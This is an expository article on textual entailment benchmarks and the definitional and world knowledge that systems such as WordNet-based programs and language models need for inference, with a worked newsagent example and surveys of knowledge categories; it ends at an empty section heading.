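# Why Language Models and Other Text-Understanding Systems Miss Common-Sense and Definitional Inferences

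## Textual entailment and the knowledge a text leaves unsaid

From the sentence "A soldier was killed in a gun battle", a reader concludes that someone shot the soldier, that the soldier died and that there was a fight, though the sentence states none of these things. The reader infers them from knowledge of words and of the world, and a program that answers questions about a text or summarises it has to do the same. The example comes from *Augmenting WordNet for Deep Understanding of Text*, a 2008 paper by Clark, Fellbaum and colleagues at Boeing, Princeton and the University of Southern California. The paper cites a 1981 estimate by the psychologist Arthur Graesser that a text carries about eight implicit facts for each explicit one. The estimate is rough, but even if the true number were two, most of the facts a text conveys would be implicit.

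The reader can be certain that the soldier died, because dying is part of the meaning of "killed". The reader also infers that the soldier was shot, because people killed in gun battles usually are, but this inference is less certain, since a truck could have run the soldier over during the battle.

### The entailment task

Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a series of yearly shared tasks that began in 2005, tested this ability. In a shared task, the organisers give every team the same problems and score the answers. Each RTE problem pairs a text (T) with a hypothesis (H), and the system must decide whether H follows from T. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the later editions, defined entailment in its *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009): T entails H "if a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The definition assumes that the reader has an ordinary command of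 the language and common background knowledge.

NIST's example is a news item in which the internet company Yahoo announces that it is buying Overture Services for $1.63 billion. The hypothesis "Overture was acquired by Yahoo" is labeled entailment, "Overture bought Yahoo" is labeled contradiction, and "Yahoo manufactures cars" is labeled unknown, because the item neither supports nor contradicts it. Many teams used a simpler two-way version that merges contradiction and unknown into "no entailment".

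NIST told annotators, in capitals, to judge H by the text and common knowledge together, never by common knowledge alone. This rule explains the label for the cars, which may look odd because anyone who has heard of Yahoo knows that it makes none. In another of NIST's examples, the text reports that an astronaut's capsule was recovered on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing, and the hypothesis is that mankind first touched the moon in 1969. Most readers know that this is true, but the label is still "unknown" because the text does not give the year of the recovery, which a reader would need to date the landing. A program that only reports what it has stored about the moon gets this pair wrong.

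The "most likely true" standard is weaker than logical entailment, which requires H to hold in every possible circumstance in which T holds. Under RTE, "John purchased the book" entails "John paid for the book", although one can imagine a purchase without payment. Even by this standard, "Mary criticized the proposal" does not entail that she rejected it. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack et al., 2018) adds a case that depends on how people talk. A reader who is told that most of the passengers in a crash survived infers that some died, yet the statement would still be true if everyone had lived.

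In other respects RTE is stricter than logic. A self-contradictory text logically implies every statement, and a few axioms imply theorems that take a hundred steps to prove, but these conclusions do not count in RTE because no ordinary reader draws them. Added information can also cancel an entailment in RTE, which a new premise never does to a logical proof. For example, "Bill is so responsible" normally entails that Bill is responsible, but not when the sentence before it reports that he has overslept again and missed the start of a meeting.

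Korman and colleagues think that the organisers' wording, though the most widely cited, is slightly wrong. If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, he most probably lost, but "John entered a million-ticket raffle" does not entail "John lost the raffle". They would ask whether a typical reader has good reason to infer H itself, rather than that H is probably true. They add that the answer depends on the reader. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, who know the city, and perhaps for few others. This dependence on the reader is the more awkward problem for a benchmark, because it means "common background knowledge" has no fixed boundary.

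In practice, annotators decide what counts as entailment. For RTE-3, three people judged each pair. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, report that any two of them agreed on 87.8% of pairs on average. The organisers removed 19.2% of the pairs because of disagreements, then 9.4% of the remainder as controversial, too difficult or too similar to others. The 800 pairs in the final test set are therefore the clearer cases, and debatable questions seldom explain a system's errors on them.

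Slightly more than half of the test pairs were negative, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 51%. Most of the 26 teams scored between 59% and 66%, and the best reached 80%. One entry scored 61% by only tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on, and then measuring how similar the two passages were as strings. An accuracy in the low sixties is therefore weak evidence that a system had any knowledge of soldiers, purchases or raffles.

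Readers still disagreed about entailment after the field moved to larger datasets and renamed the task natural language inference. *Lost in Inference* (2024) compares language models' answers with the majority view of 100 annotators per pair instead of the original labels. On MNLI, one of the datasets, this raised the models' average accuracy by more than five points, so some of the apparent model errors were due to questionable labels.

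### Kinds of knowledge

Implicit knowledge is what a reader must already know to infer H, and it comes in several kinds. Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, examined pairs from the RTE-3 test set by hand to identify what each required. To infer "convicted" from "found guilty", a reader needs only definitional knowledge, in this case the meaning of "convicted".

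Inferring "bears attack people" from "bears kill people" requires world knowledge, which is knowledge about how things usually are. The meaning of "kill" does not include attacking, since cold or poison can kill without attacking anyone, but the reader knows that bears usually kill people by attacking them.

Some of this knowledge is grammatical and falls between knowledge of words and knowledge of the world. To recognize that "Marquez is a winner" entails "Marquez won", a program must connect the noun "winner" with the verb "win" and identify the noun's role in the action. A winner is the person who wins, while an employee is the person someone employs. A morphosemantic link records both the connection and the role.

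Clark and colleagues admit that the boundary between word knowledge and world knowledge is fuzzy. For example, they classify the inference from "shot dead" to "murder" as world knowledge, but a lawyer might well call it a question of what "murder" means, and would add that the inference is unreliable. The distinction is still useful because a dictionary is a plausible source of definitions but a poor source of world knowledge, such as the habits of bears.

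### Where systems get their knowledge

The systems of the 2000s mostly took their word knowledge from WordNet, a lexical database built by hand at Princeton. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes its basic unit, the synonym set, which groups words that share one meaning. "Leaf" belongs to three such sets, for the part of a plant, the sheet of a book and the hinged flap of a table. The sets are linked, and the most useful link for entailment leads from a term to its hypernym, a more general term. These links lead from "sugar maple" to "maple", then to "tree" and on to "plant". A program that follows them can infer that whoever planted a maple planted a tree. Most sets also carry a gloss, a short definition in ordinary English.

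At RTE-3, 21 of the 26 teams used WordNet, which had gaps that mattered for inference. It lists the senses of "leaf" but gives a program no way to choose among them in a sentence. Its glosses are prose written for human readers, so a program must translate them into a formal notation before using them. The database is still in use, and a free successor, Open English Wordnet, holds 120,564 synonym sets.

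Paraphrase rules were an attempt to collect broader knowledge without writing it down by hand. Each rule has the form "if X stands in relation 1 to Y, then X stands in relation 2 to Y". *Discovery of Inference Rules for Question Answering* (Lin and Pantel, 2001) describes DIRT, a program that finds such rules in newspaper text. DIRT takes two phrases, such as "X finds a solution to Y" and "X solves Y", and compares the words that fill the slots. In both phrases, "committee", "government" and "sheriff" appear as X, and "crisis" and "problem" appear as Y. Because the words overlap, DIRT treats the phrases as close in meaning. A shared "sheriff" counts for more than a shared "he", because "he" can fill almost any slot.

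The method yielded 12 million rules, some of which go well beyond dictionary definitions, such as the rule that if X marries Y, then X lives with Y. It also produced the rule that if Y stays in X, then Y leaves X, probably because troops, tourists and diplomats both stay in countries and leave them. Phrases with opposite meanings can therefore appear with the same nouns. Clark and colleagues, who used the collection in their 2008 system, judged informally that about half of the rules were reliable.

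A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how text continues by training on an enormous quantity of it. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To continue "The court found him guilty, and so he was" with the right word, the network must have learned something about convictions. What it learns is spread over billions of numerical parameters rather than stored as entries or rules. Nobody can look up "newsagent" in a model, so the usual way to find out whether it has a fact is to ask it. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the fact or that it has the fact but failed to use it.

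### Three ways to fail

An inference can fail because a system lacks a fact it needs. One RTE-3 pair requires a program to know that "coeliacs" are people with coeliac disease. Clark and colleagues found in 2007 that the WordNet database had the word "coeliac" but not in that sense, although it did link diabetes to "diabetic". The remedy was to add the missing sense.

In other cases the fact is available but the system does not use it. WordNet defined "convicted" as "pronounced or proved guilty", which is the fact needed for the pair about the guilty verdict. Two projects had translated WordNet's definitions into logic, but both had trouble with this one, so it was of little help to a program.

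*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this second kind of failure in 13 language models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it either when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears or when asked about it straight after that passage. More than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts had to be right. It counted the fact as known only if the model met the same standard on four questions without the passage, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

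GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. When they could write out intermediate reasoning first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The standard is strict, since one wrong answer out of four makes a fact count as unknown. Even so, the result shows that a wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the fact. Other researchers have reached the same conclusion by examining models' internal states. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites several studies that recovered the correct answer from these states when the model's output was wrong.

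These experiments test encyclopaedic facts with questions that ask for each fact directly. In a common-sense inference, the reader has to supply the fact unprompted, as the reader of the soldier sentence must supply the fact that guns fire bullets. A model could therefore pass every test of recall and still fail to use a fact when a conclusion depends on it.

The remaining possibility is that the system uses the fact on some attempts and not on others. A program that looks up fixed entries and applies fixed rules gives the same answer to the same pair every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put easy questions to 18 models six times each. Roughly half of the models' shortfall from a perfect score came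 from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right on only some of the six attempts.

This kind of failure overlaps with the previous one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes correct answers that are among a model's least probable outputs, and which further training can make the model recall reliably without teaching it anything new. If a model produces a fact only once in fifty attempts, a single attempt will usually miss it, so finding out whether the fact is there requires repeated attempts.

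The early systems and the models of 2026 fail in different ways and at very different rates. Most entries at RTE-3 got between 34% and 41% of the pairs wrong. When Clark and colleagues examined the errors of their 2008 system, they found that the most significant cause was a lack of world knowledge. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in late 2026 were wrong on 2–4% of single attempts, but on a different set of questions, more than half of which include a picture.

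## One inference worked through: from newsagent to newspaper vendor

In April 2009 Ian Tomlinson died in the City of London after a police officer struck him during protests against a G20 summit. One news report describes him meeting riot police "as he returned home from his work as a newsagent". This report became the text (T) in pair 20 of the RTE-5 test set, and the hypothesis (H) is "Ian Tomlinson was a newspaper vendor". The correct label is entailment. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues explain in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that three annotators had to agree on a label before a pair could enter the data set. Boeing's entailment system, BLUE, answered "unknown".

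In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018), Peter Clark works out what a program would have to know to get this pair and 18 others right. Clark, one of the researchers behind BLUE, wrote the note in June 2010 and posted it online eight years later. He asks which facts lead from T to H, leaving aside programs that guess from surface similarity. He looks for those facts mainly in WordNet's glosses, which he treats as if they had already been translated fully and correctly into logic, though he admits that nobody had done this.

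Clark picked his 19 pairs from the test set of 600 because they interested him. BLUE failed on 15 of them, although Clark and Harrison's *An Inference-Based Approach to Recognizing Entailment* reports that it got 61.5% of the whole set right on the two-way version of the task. We can therefore learn from the note what a particular inference requires, but not how often such inferences come up. Clark also worked alone, so nobody checked whether a second analyst would have found the same steps. His introduction dates RTE-5 to 2005, the year of the first RTE, but RTE-5 ran in 2009 and includes a report of Tomlinson's death that year.

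### The five steps

T is about 100 words long and also mentions a police officer, a bystander and a fund manager from New York. Clark shortens it to "Ian Tomlinson...work[ed] as a newsagent", and he remarks that deciding which parts of a text matter is itself hard for a program. In shortening it, he also resolves the "his" in "his work" to Tomlinson. Five steps then lead to H, and Clark states only the first four.

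1. *Whoever works as a newsagent is a newsagent.* (Clark) This is knowledge of what the phrase "work as" means. WordNet's links connect one word or set phrase to another and cannot express a pattern with an open slot, so they did not hold it. Without this step, a program has a man, some work and a newsagent, and no reason to think that the man is the newsagent. Clark adds that the phrase has this meaning "here", and the caution is right, since a student who works as Father Christmas every December is not Father Christmas.

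2. *A newsagent is someone who sells newspapers.* (Clark) This is definitional knowledge, and WordNet held it: the gloss reads "someone who sells newspapers". The whole inference depends on this step, because the word "newspaper" appears nowhere in T. A program that lacks the definition cannot get from Tomlinson to newspapers at all.

3. *Someone who sells newspapers is a seller of newspapers.* (Clark) Here the program needs a morphosemantic link. WordNet connects "seller" with "sell", and WordNet's *Standoff Files* include a separate list that sorts such links into 14 relations. Without the relation, a program cannot tell whether a seller does the selling or is the thing sold, and the ending of the word does not settle the matter, since a bestseller is something that people buy.

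4. *A seller is a vendor.* (Clark) This is knowledge of synonyms, and WordNet held it outright, with both words in one synonym set. Without it the program arrives at "seller of newspapers" and finds no vendor. The same set also contains "trafficker", so a program that trusted it completely would conclude that Tomlinson was a newspaper trafficker.

5. *A vendor of newspapers is a newspaper vendor.* (not in Clark's note) This is grammatical knowledge about how English puts two nouns together, and WordNet's links did not hold it. A program that lacks it can have every fact right and still reject H, because the two phrases differ. No simple rule will do, since a street vendor does not sell streets. BLUE had a crude substitute: it let the relation between a noun and its modifier match any other relation.

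Readers take these steps without noticing them. Cabrio and Magnini (2014), in *Decomposing Semantic Inferences*, call the inferences in RTE fairly superficial from a human point of view, because they seldom involve long chains of reasoning. But five steps are a long chain for a program that applies one stored fact at a time. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time.

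### Why BLUE missed it

Clark records BLUE's answer without explaining it, but the description of the system suggests a reason. BLUE compared the words of T and H through WordNet's links, and Clark and Harrison don't mention any use of WordNet's glosses, or definitions, in the 2009 version. If that version didn't use the glosses, it didn't use the definition of "newsagent", even though the definition was in the database.

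WordNet's links alone nearly connect "newsagent" to "vendor". An online dictionary that reproduces WordNet's entries shows under *NEWSAGENT* that a newsagent is a kind of shopkeeper and a shopkeeper a kind of merchant, and under *VENDOR* that a vendor is also a kind of merchant. Neither word is a hypernym of the other, so a program that climbs from "newsagent" to more general terms never reaches "vendor". HyperDic, another copy of WordNet's data, lists fruiterers, flower girls, peddlers and ticket agents among the vendors under *vender*, but no newsagents.

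WordNet gives "newsvendor" as a synonym of "newsagent". If H had been "Ian Tomlinson was a newsvendor", BLUE could have matched it in one step. The organisers happened to write "newspaper vendor" as two words, and the links could not connect either word to one in T.

The entry for "newsagent" might also lead a strict reader to doubt that H follows, because in Britain a newsagent usually keeps a shop, while a newspaper vendor usually stands in the street. The doubt is small under the "most likely true" standard, since both sell newspapers.

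Boeing had tried the glosses a year earlier, at RTE-4, with poor results. Clark and Harrison's *Recognizing Textual Entailment with Logical Inference* reports that 39 answers in the strictest run relied on an inference rule, and that only two of these were successes that came from a gloss. One of the two was luck. BLUE inferred that corn prices increase from a report that they had "hit new highs", but it used a definition of scoring in a game, "gain points in a game", and would have drawn the same conclusion from "new lows". The glosses that helped were typically very short, so the four words on newsagents might have helped too.

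Developers had little incentive to teach BLUE about newsagents, because getting one more pair right out of 600 would raise its score by only a sixth of a percentage point.

### From winner to recipient

In pair 343, a single paraphrase rule links "winner" to "recipient". T reports that the American football player Reggie Bush will leave college football for the professional draft, and its next sentence calls him "The Heisman Trophy winner". H states that he is the recipient of the Heisman Trophy. Clark found no link between the two words in WordNet, but the DIRT collection includes the rule that if X is the winner of Y, then X is the recipient of Y. The rule holds for trophies, though Clark points out that it has exceptions, since the winner of an election does not receive the election.

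BLUE used DIRT and still answered "unknown", possibly because its developers had switched off DIRT's noun rules, which they found much less reliable than the verb rules. This rule depends on the noun "winner". BLUE also had to work out that "The Heisman Trophy winner" was Bush, who is named in the previous sentence. Clark does not establish which of these was the problem, but either alone would have made the rule useless.

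Pair 408 of the same data set runs in the opposite direction. From a description of the novelist Doris Lessing as "recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature", the reader has to conclude that she won the prize in 2007. Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues, in *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, split this inference into four smaller ones:

- the "2007 Nobel Prize" is the Nobel Prize "in 2007";
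- the phrase after Lessing's name means that she is the recipient;
- a recipient of a prize received it;
- whoever received the prize won it.

Rearranging "2007 Nobel Prize" is the same kind of step as changing "vendor of newspapers" to "newspaper vendor", and this time the analysts wrote it down. They also treat "received" and "won" as synonyms, which is as loose as the DIRT rule, since people can receive a parcel without winning it.

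Their study is a useful check on Clark's method because two annotators worked on 90 pairs drawn at random from RTE-5, with equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and unknowns. The download page, FBK's *te specialized data sets*, lists 203 single-step pairs made from those 90. Ordinary pairs can therefore be broken into steps too, not just the ones Clark found interesting.

### The river and its banks

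BLUE answered pair 341 correctly, although WordNet lacked the required fact that a river overflows its banks when it floods. T is a news item about volunteers filling sandbags to protect the Canadian city of Winnipeg "in the war against the Red River of the North flood". H is "Red River will overflow its banks". Clark comments that this inference seems as if it should be easy.

WordNet's glosses come close to implying that a flooding river overflows its banks. They define a flood as a body of water rising and "overflowing onto normally dry land", a bank as sloping land, especially the slope beside a body of water, and to overflow as to run over a limit or brim. Anyone who reads the three definitions together will picture the water going over the bank, but only because they already know that the bank lies between the river and the dry land and holds the river in, which isn't in the glosses.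 Being beside the water isn't enough, since a towpath is too, and nobody would describe a flood as a river overflowing its towpath.

Clark then tried two collections of simple facts that programs had extracted from text, PowerSet's Factz and DART. These did contain "rivers can overflow banks" and "floods can overflow banks". Both statements are about what can happen, but the inference requires knowing what does happen when a river floods. In Factz, the statement about rivers came from three articles on hurricanes and typhoons.

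Near misses of this kind were common. Clark and Harrison describe one from RTE-4, in which a program must infer from Clinton's re-election that Clinton wins elections. WordNet defines "elect" as selecting by a vote and an election as a vote to select the winner, but it doesn't include the fact that the person elected is the winner.

There is no record of how BLUE reached the right answer on the flood, but it could have done so simply by matching words. WordNet lists "flood" and "overflow" as synonyms, and BLUE accepted a hypothesis even when one part of it matched nothing in T. "Red River" matches itself, "overflow" matches "flood", and "banks" can go unmatched. The same method would also have accepted "Red River will overflow its rooftops".

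The tolerance for one mismatch did cause errors of this sort elsewhere. In a separate RTE-5 task, systems had to search news articles for sentences that entail a given hypothesis. For "The United States provided aid to Nepal", BLUE chose many sentences about aid from Japan, because it allowed "United States" to go unmatched. Only 22% of the sentences it chose for that hypothesis were correct.

BLUE got the newsagent pair wrong even though WordNet contained the definition, and it got the flood pair right even though WordNet lacked the crucial fact. A correct answer therefore does not show that a program followed the reasoning a person would give for it.

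### Shared words without entailment

Clark also included three pairs in which H reuses T's words but does not follow from T. BLUE wrongly answered "yes" to all three.

Pair 2 is about the European Union's limits on what phone companies may charge customers abroad. The cap for a text message will fall to 11 euro cents, "from about 29 cents on average today", and the cap for outgoing calls will fall from 46 cents a minute to 43. H is "A roaming text cost 46 euro cents". Every word of H occurs in T, but 46 cents is the current cap for a minute's call, not the price of a text.

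Clark would have a program refute H by reasoning about prices. A cap is the most that something may cost, and a cap that falls from 29 cents was at 29 cents before. A text therefore cost at most 29 cents, which rules out 46. WordNet provides part of this reasoning by defining "cap" as an upper limit on what is allowed. But the 29 cents in T is an average, so some texts could still have cost 46. An ordinary reader rejects H more simply, because 46 cents is the price of something else in T.

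In pair 11, a space capsule is carrying "a Russian cosmonaut, an American astronaut and U.S. billionaire tourist Charles Simonyi". H is "Charles Simonyi is a Russian cosmonaut", and every word of H except "is" occurs in T. The program has to recognize that T lists three people. Grammar alone is unreliable, because "Einstein, an Austrian citizen and brilliant scientist" also strings descriptions together but refers to one man. World knowledge helps, since a person described as Russian is usually not also American, and a professional astronaut is not a tourist.

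Pair 7 is the only case where Clark disputes the official label. In T, IBM may pay up to $6.5 billion for Sun Microsystems, whose shares had closed at $4.97. H is "The price of Sun Microsystems is $4.97". The annotators rejected this, but Clark thinks "yes" is a reasonable answer, because people often name a company when they mean its shares. The figure looks silly only because T is about buying the whole company. A program could answer "yes" because it understood this usage or merely because it found all of H's words in T, and it would get the same score either way.

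Bentivogli and colleagues found that in the RTE-5 test set, T contained on average 77% of H's words when it entailed H, 79% when it contradicted H, and 62% when the pair was unknown. Counting shared words therefore helps identify unknown pairs, but it cannot separate contradictions from entailments. Only 15% of the pairs were contradictions, so a program could ignore this problem and lose little accuracy. A baseline that only counted shared words scored 57.5% on the two-way task, four points below the median team.

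Counting shared words fails in the other direction on the newsagent pair. Of the six words in "Ian Tomlinson was a newspaper vendor", only "Ian", "Tomlinson" and "a" occur in T. That 50% overlap is well below even the average for unknown pairs, so a program that relied on it would most likely have rejected the hypothesis, even though it follows from the meaning of "newsagent".

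## Two counts of the knowledge that entailment pairs require

A program needs the definition of "newsagent" to justify the right answer to pair 20. Two groups of researchers counted how often entailment pairs require definitions and other kinds of knowledge. Each group took a sample of pairs, worked out by hand what a person has to know to judge them, and sorted that knowledge into kinds. Their results differ, largely because they counted different things.

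### Thirteen kinds of knowledge in RTE-3

Clark and colleagues (2007) analyzed 100 RTE-3 pairs, a quarter of those labeled entailment in the test set. To set most of the grammar aside, they imagined a program that had already parsed every sentence correctly and worked out what each pronoun referred to. They sorted the program's remaining work into 13 kinds.

The easiest pairs require only matching. If T begins "The Gurkhas come from Nepal and...", a program can derive "The Gurkhas come from Nepal" by dropping the rest of the sentence.

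Six kinds concern words and how they combine. A reader needs synonyms to match licensing "procedures" with licensing "processes", and hypernyms to see that someone who served at a company worked for it. The pair about Marquez requires linking the noun "winner" to the verb "won", and the pair about the guilty verdict requires the definition of "convicted". The other two kinds involve compound nouns. The reader has to infer from "physicist Hawking" that Hawking is a physicist, and has to recognize that "process" can be dropped from "single-run production process" with little loss of meaning.

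World knowledge also comes in several kinds. General world knowledge includes the habits of bears and the fact that people who set up tree farms plant trees. Core theories cover basic matters such as space, time and goals. For example, a reader can infer that people from the high mountains of Nepal are from Nepal because the mountains are in Nepal. Frames and scripts describe stock situations. When T reports that Kiesbauer was the target of a letter bomb, the reader knows how letter bombs work and concludes that somebody sent one to Kiesbauer. The reader would use the same knowledge to accept "mailed" and reject "thrown at", although throwing is just as closely associated with bombs.

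The rest of the list covers several kinds of knowledge. Some phrases imply that an action took place, so a campaigner who "won the battle to" do something did it. Some words can stand in for related ones, so if revenue from stores pays for a project, the stores pay for it. Readers also have to learn certain conventions separately, such as putting the years of a person's birth and death after their name.

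General world knowledge was the largest kind, and very few pairs needed only grammar, synonyms and hypernyms. A pair could belong to several kinds at once. Clark and colleagues report no check on whether other people would have sorted the pairs the same way. General world knowledge is also the most loosely defined kind. It includes the step from cutting "tracts of forest" to cutting trees, which another analyst might have attributed to the meaning of "forest".

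They also looked for these facts in the DIRT collection of paraphrase rules. It had rules for three of their nine examples of general world knowledge, including the one about bears. But the rule for that example, "if X kills Y, then X attacks Y", also implies that cold and poison attack whatever they kill. DIRT could not cover the step from tree farms to planted trees, because each of its rules has to link the same X and Y on both sides.

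### Twenty categories in RTE-5

LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, studied the knowledge that grammar and WordNet could not supply. They started with 600 RTE-5 pairs and discarded the 35% labeled unknown. They also discarded pairs that a program could settle mostly or entirely with grammar, synonyms, hypernyms and coreference (recognizing that two expressions refer to the same thing). This left 108 pairs, about 28% of the entailments and contradictions.

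One of the two authors then spent more than three months writing a proof for each pair, meaning a step-by-step sketch of the reasoning that leads from T to the label. In pair 56, T is a CNN report about Nadya Suleman, a Californian who had given birth to octuplets in January. She has four of them at home, "along with her six other children". H is that Nadya Suleman has 14 children. The proof uses two pieces of knowledge:

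1. Octuplets are eight children. (definition)
2. 8 + 6 = 14. (arithmetic)

A program that only added the numbers in that sentence would get 4 + 6 = 10, which is how many children are at home. Using eight instead of four requires knowing what "octuplets" means and that the four babies who are not at home are hers too. The published proof is condensed and leaves this second fact unstated. Another unstated step is that the six and the eight don't overlap, which follows from the word "other".

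The 108 proofs contain 221 statements of background knowledge, about two per pair. LoBue and Yates defined 20 categories, and five undergraduates with no background in language processing sorted the statements into them. The table lists the eight largest categories, followed by one that the students found difficult. The last column shows how well the students agreed, with 1 being perfect agreement.

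| Category | Example | Share of statements | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 16.5% | 0.927 |
| Functionality | A person has only one father | 8.7% | 0.663 |
| Definitions | A "seat" holds one person | 7.8% | 0.633 |
| Preconditions | Naturalized citizens were born somewhere else | 7.1% | 0.775 |
| Support and opposition | Whoever founds something supports it | 6.6% | 0.684 |
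| Arithmetic | 115 passengers + 6 crew = 121 people | 6.1% | 0.968 |
| Membership | A minister is part of the government | 5.2% | 0.663 |
| Cause and effect | A person whom an organization welcomes in then belongs to it | 4.9% | 0.591 |
| Prominent relationship | A painter linked to a painting probably painted it | 3.8% | 0.145 |

A relation is functional if it allows only one answer, as "father of" does. A precondition is something that must already hold for an action to be possible or to succeed. For example, a car must be at the car wash before anyone can wash it there. Like most common-sense knowledge, the examples are usually, but not always, true. For instance, some people are born in a country without receiving its citizenship and are naturalized there later.

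LoBue and Yates wanted to know which kinds of knowledge researchers had neglected. They estimate that familiar categories such as geography, membership, and cause and effect supplied only about 40% of the knowledge the proofs needed. Projects that collected facts automatically had mostly ignored definitions and arithmetic, the two kinds of knowledge the octuplets proof requires.

The 20 categories covered 215 of the 221 statements, or 97%. LoBue and Yates devised the categories by inspecting the same data, so a fresh sample would probably contain more statements that fit none of them. One of the six uncovered statements was that motorcycle manufacturers often sponsor teams in motorcycle sports.

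### How well the students agreed

The measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 therefore means that the students agreed no more often than they would by chance. For all categories together, kappa was 0.678. Given how often the students used each category, two of them sorting at random would agree on about 7% of the statements. The actual figure was about 70%, which is respectable with 20 categories to choose from.

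Agreement varied widely by category. Students almost always recognized arithmetic and geography, but kappa was only 0.145 for prominent relationships and 0.180 for argument types, which are facts about what sort of thing can take part in a relation. "Painters paint paintings" was supposed to count as a prominent relationship because it identifies the likely link between a painter and a painting. "People adopt children" was supposed to count as an argument type because it means that whoever adopts a child is a person. The two sentences look alike, and readers can tell which category each belongs to only by reading the whole proof. Merging the two categories raised kappa only to 0.250.

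LoBue and Yates still think these categories are well defined and blame unclear wording and too little training. They may be right, but the 3.8% share for prominent relationships is unreliable until someone repeats the exercise with better instructions. The share for geography is more reliable, although the instructions inflated it somewhat by giving geography precedence over parts for facts that fit both categories, such as "Canberra is part of Australia."

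### Why the counts differ

General world knowledge ranked first in Clark and colleagues' count, and geography ranked first in LoBue and Yates's. The two results do not conflict, because LoBue and Yates had no category called general world knowledge and divided that knowledge among narrower categories. For example, one of Clark and colleagues' examples of general world knowledge depends on the fact that forests have trees, which LoBue and Yates list as a fact about parts.

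A broad category will usually have a higher count than a narrow one. Bentivogli and colleagues' study of 90 RTE-5 pairs also included a broad category, for background knowledge and general inferences. It was the most common, with 40 of the 206 steps they counted, while synonyms accounted for 11.

The samples also differed, as Clark and colleagues used only entailments, while LoBue and Yates included contradictions. This probably explains much of the share for functionality, which is mainly useful for rejecting a hypothesis. If T names one man as somebody's father and H names another, the reader needs to know that a person has only one father. Some contradictions also depend on assuming that the text is complete. In pair 208, T reports that a man called Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and H states that he is accused of robbery. The pair is labeled a contradiction,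 which is correct only if he faced no charges that T leaves out.

LoBue and Yates also threw out many of the pairs that would have fallen into Clark and colleagues' categories for synonyms and hypernyms. Their figure of 7.8% for definitions is therefore a share of the knowledge that the harder pairs require, not the share of RTE-5 pairs that need a definition. It comes to about 17 statements, from a starting set of 600 pairs.

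Finally, Clark and colleagues counted pairs, whereas LoBue and Yates counted statements, and the number of statements depends on how finely the analyst divides the reasoning. In *Towards a Taxonomy of Textual Entailments*, Przepiórkowski, Kozakoszczak and colleagues divided just over 120 RTE-3 pairs into almost 800 steps, more than six per pair. They needed eight steps to get from a long sentence about a writer who spent his later years "penning numerous biographies and history books" to the hypothesis that he "authored many biographies". Most of these steps delete or rearrange parts of the sentence, and two replace a word with a synonym. LoBue and Yates would presumably have discarded a pair like this without writing a proof.

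Przepiórkowski and colleagues wanted a complete path for every pair labeled entailment. Some paths needed steps so weak that the researchers marked the rules as "wishful thinking fallacies".

### What a reader needs and what a score requires

The count by Clark and colleagues supports the claim that a person who explains why T entails H will draw on substantial lexical and world knowledge. It does not support the claim at the start of their paper that a system needs such knowledge to score well in RTE-3, because the score depends only on the labels.

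Even people sometimes don't need the knowledge counted for a pair. Clark and colleagues point out that many readers have never seen the word "coeliacs" but can work out its meaning from its form and the context. LoBue and Yates warn that a pair may have other proofs that use different knowledge, though they expect such differences to even out over many pairs.

One RTE-3 pair shows how a program can answer correctly without the knowledge that the pair requires. T mentions "the O. J. Simpson murder trial", and H is that O. J. Simpson was accused of murder. A reader knows that a trial has a defendant and a charge, but also has to decide whether Simpson was the defendant or the victim, since "the Nicole Simpson murder trial" would refer to the trial for her murder. The reader can tell that he was the defendant because the sentence also mentions "Simpson's attorneys", which suggests that he is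 alive. A program that only found "Simpson" and "murder" in both passages would also answer "yes". It would give the same answer to "O. J. Simpson was murdered", but the test did not include that hypothesis.

LoBue and Yates kept 18% of their 600 pairs. On a test with the same mix, a program that failed on all the kept pairs and got the others right would score 82%, and one that guessed on the kept pairs would score about 91% on the two-way task. The best RTE-5 team scored 73.5%, so even its system was probably losing many points on pairs that LoBue and Yates had excluded. Some of the excluded pairs may still need world knowledge, for example to resolve a coreference, but a system could score high without the facts in the 108 proofs.

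Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010), in *Ask not what Textual Entailment can do for You*, measured how well a program could do by comparing words. Their program ignored very common words, stripped off word endings and used WordNet to judge how similar the remaining words were. It scored 61.2% on the two-way RTE-5 task. BLUE, which translated sentences into logic, scored 61.5%, a difference of only about two pairs in 600. The best team scored 12 points higher than the word-matching program, so better analysis did help some teams, but it is not clear from the scores which part. The top five systems also tended to fail on the same pairs as the word-matching program, although the correlation was moderate (0.355).

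Knowing what the pairs required did not help Clark and colleagues much at first. Their preliminary system, which used WordNet and DIRT, scored 50.9% at RTE-3, about the same as a program that gives every pair the same answer. The Boeing system had improved by RTE-5, but NIST's *RTE Track Ablation Tests (3-Way Task)* show that its two-way score rose slightly, to 62.7%, when the team removed DIRT.

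### The case for marking each step

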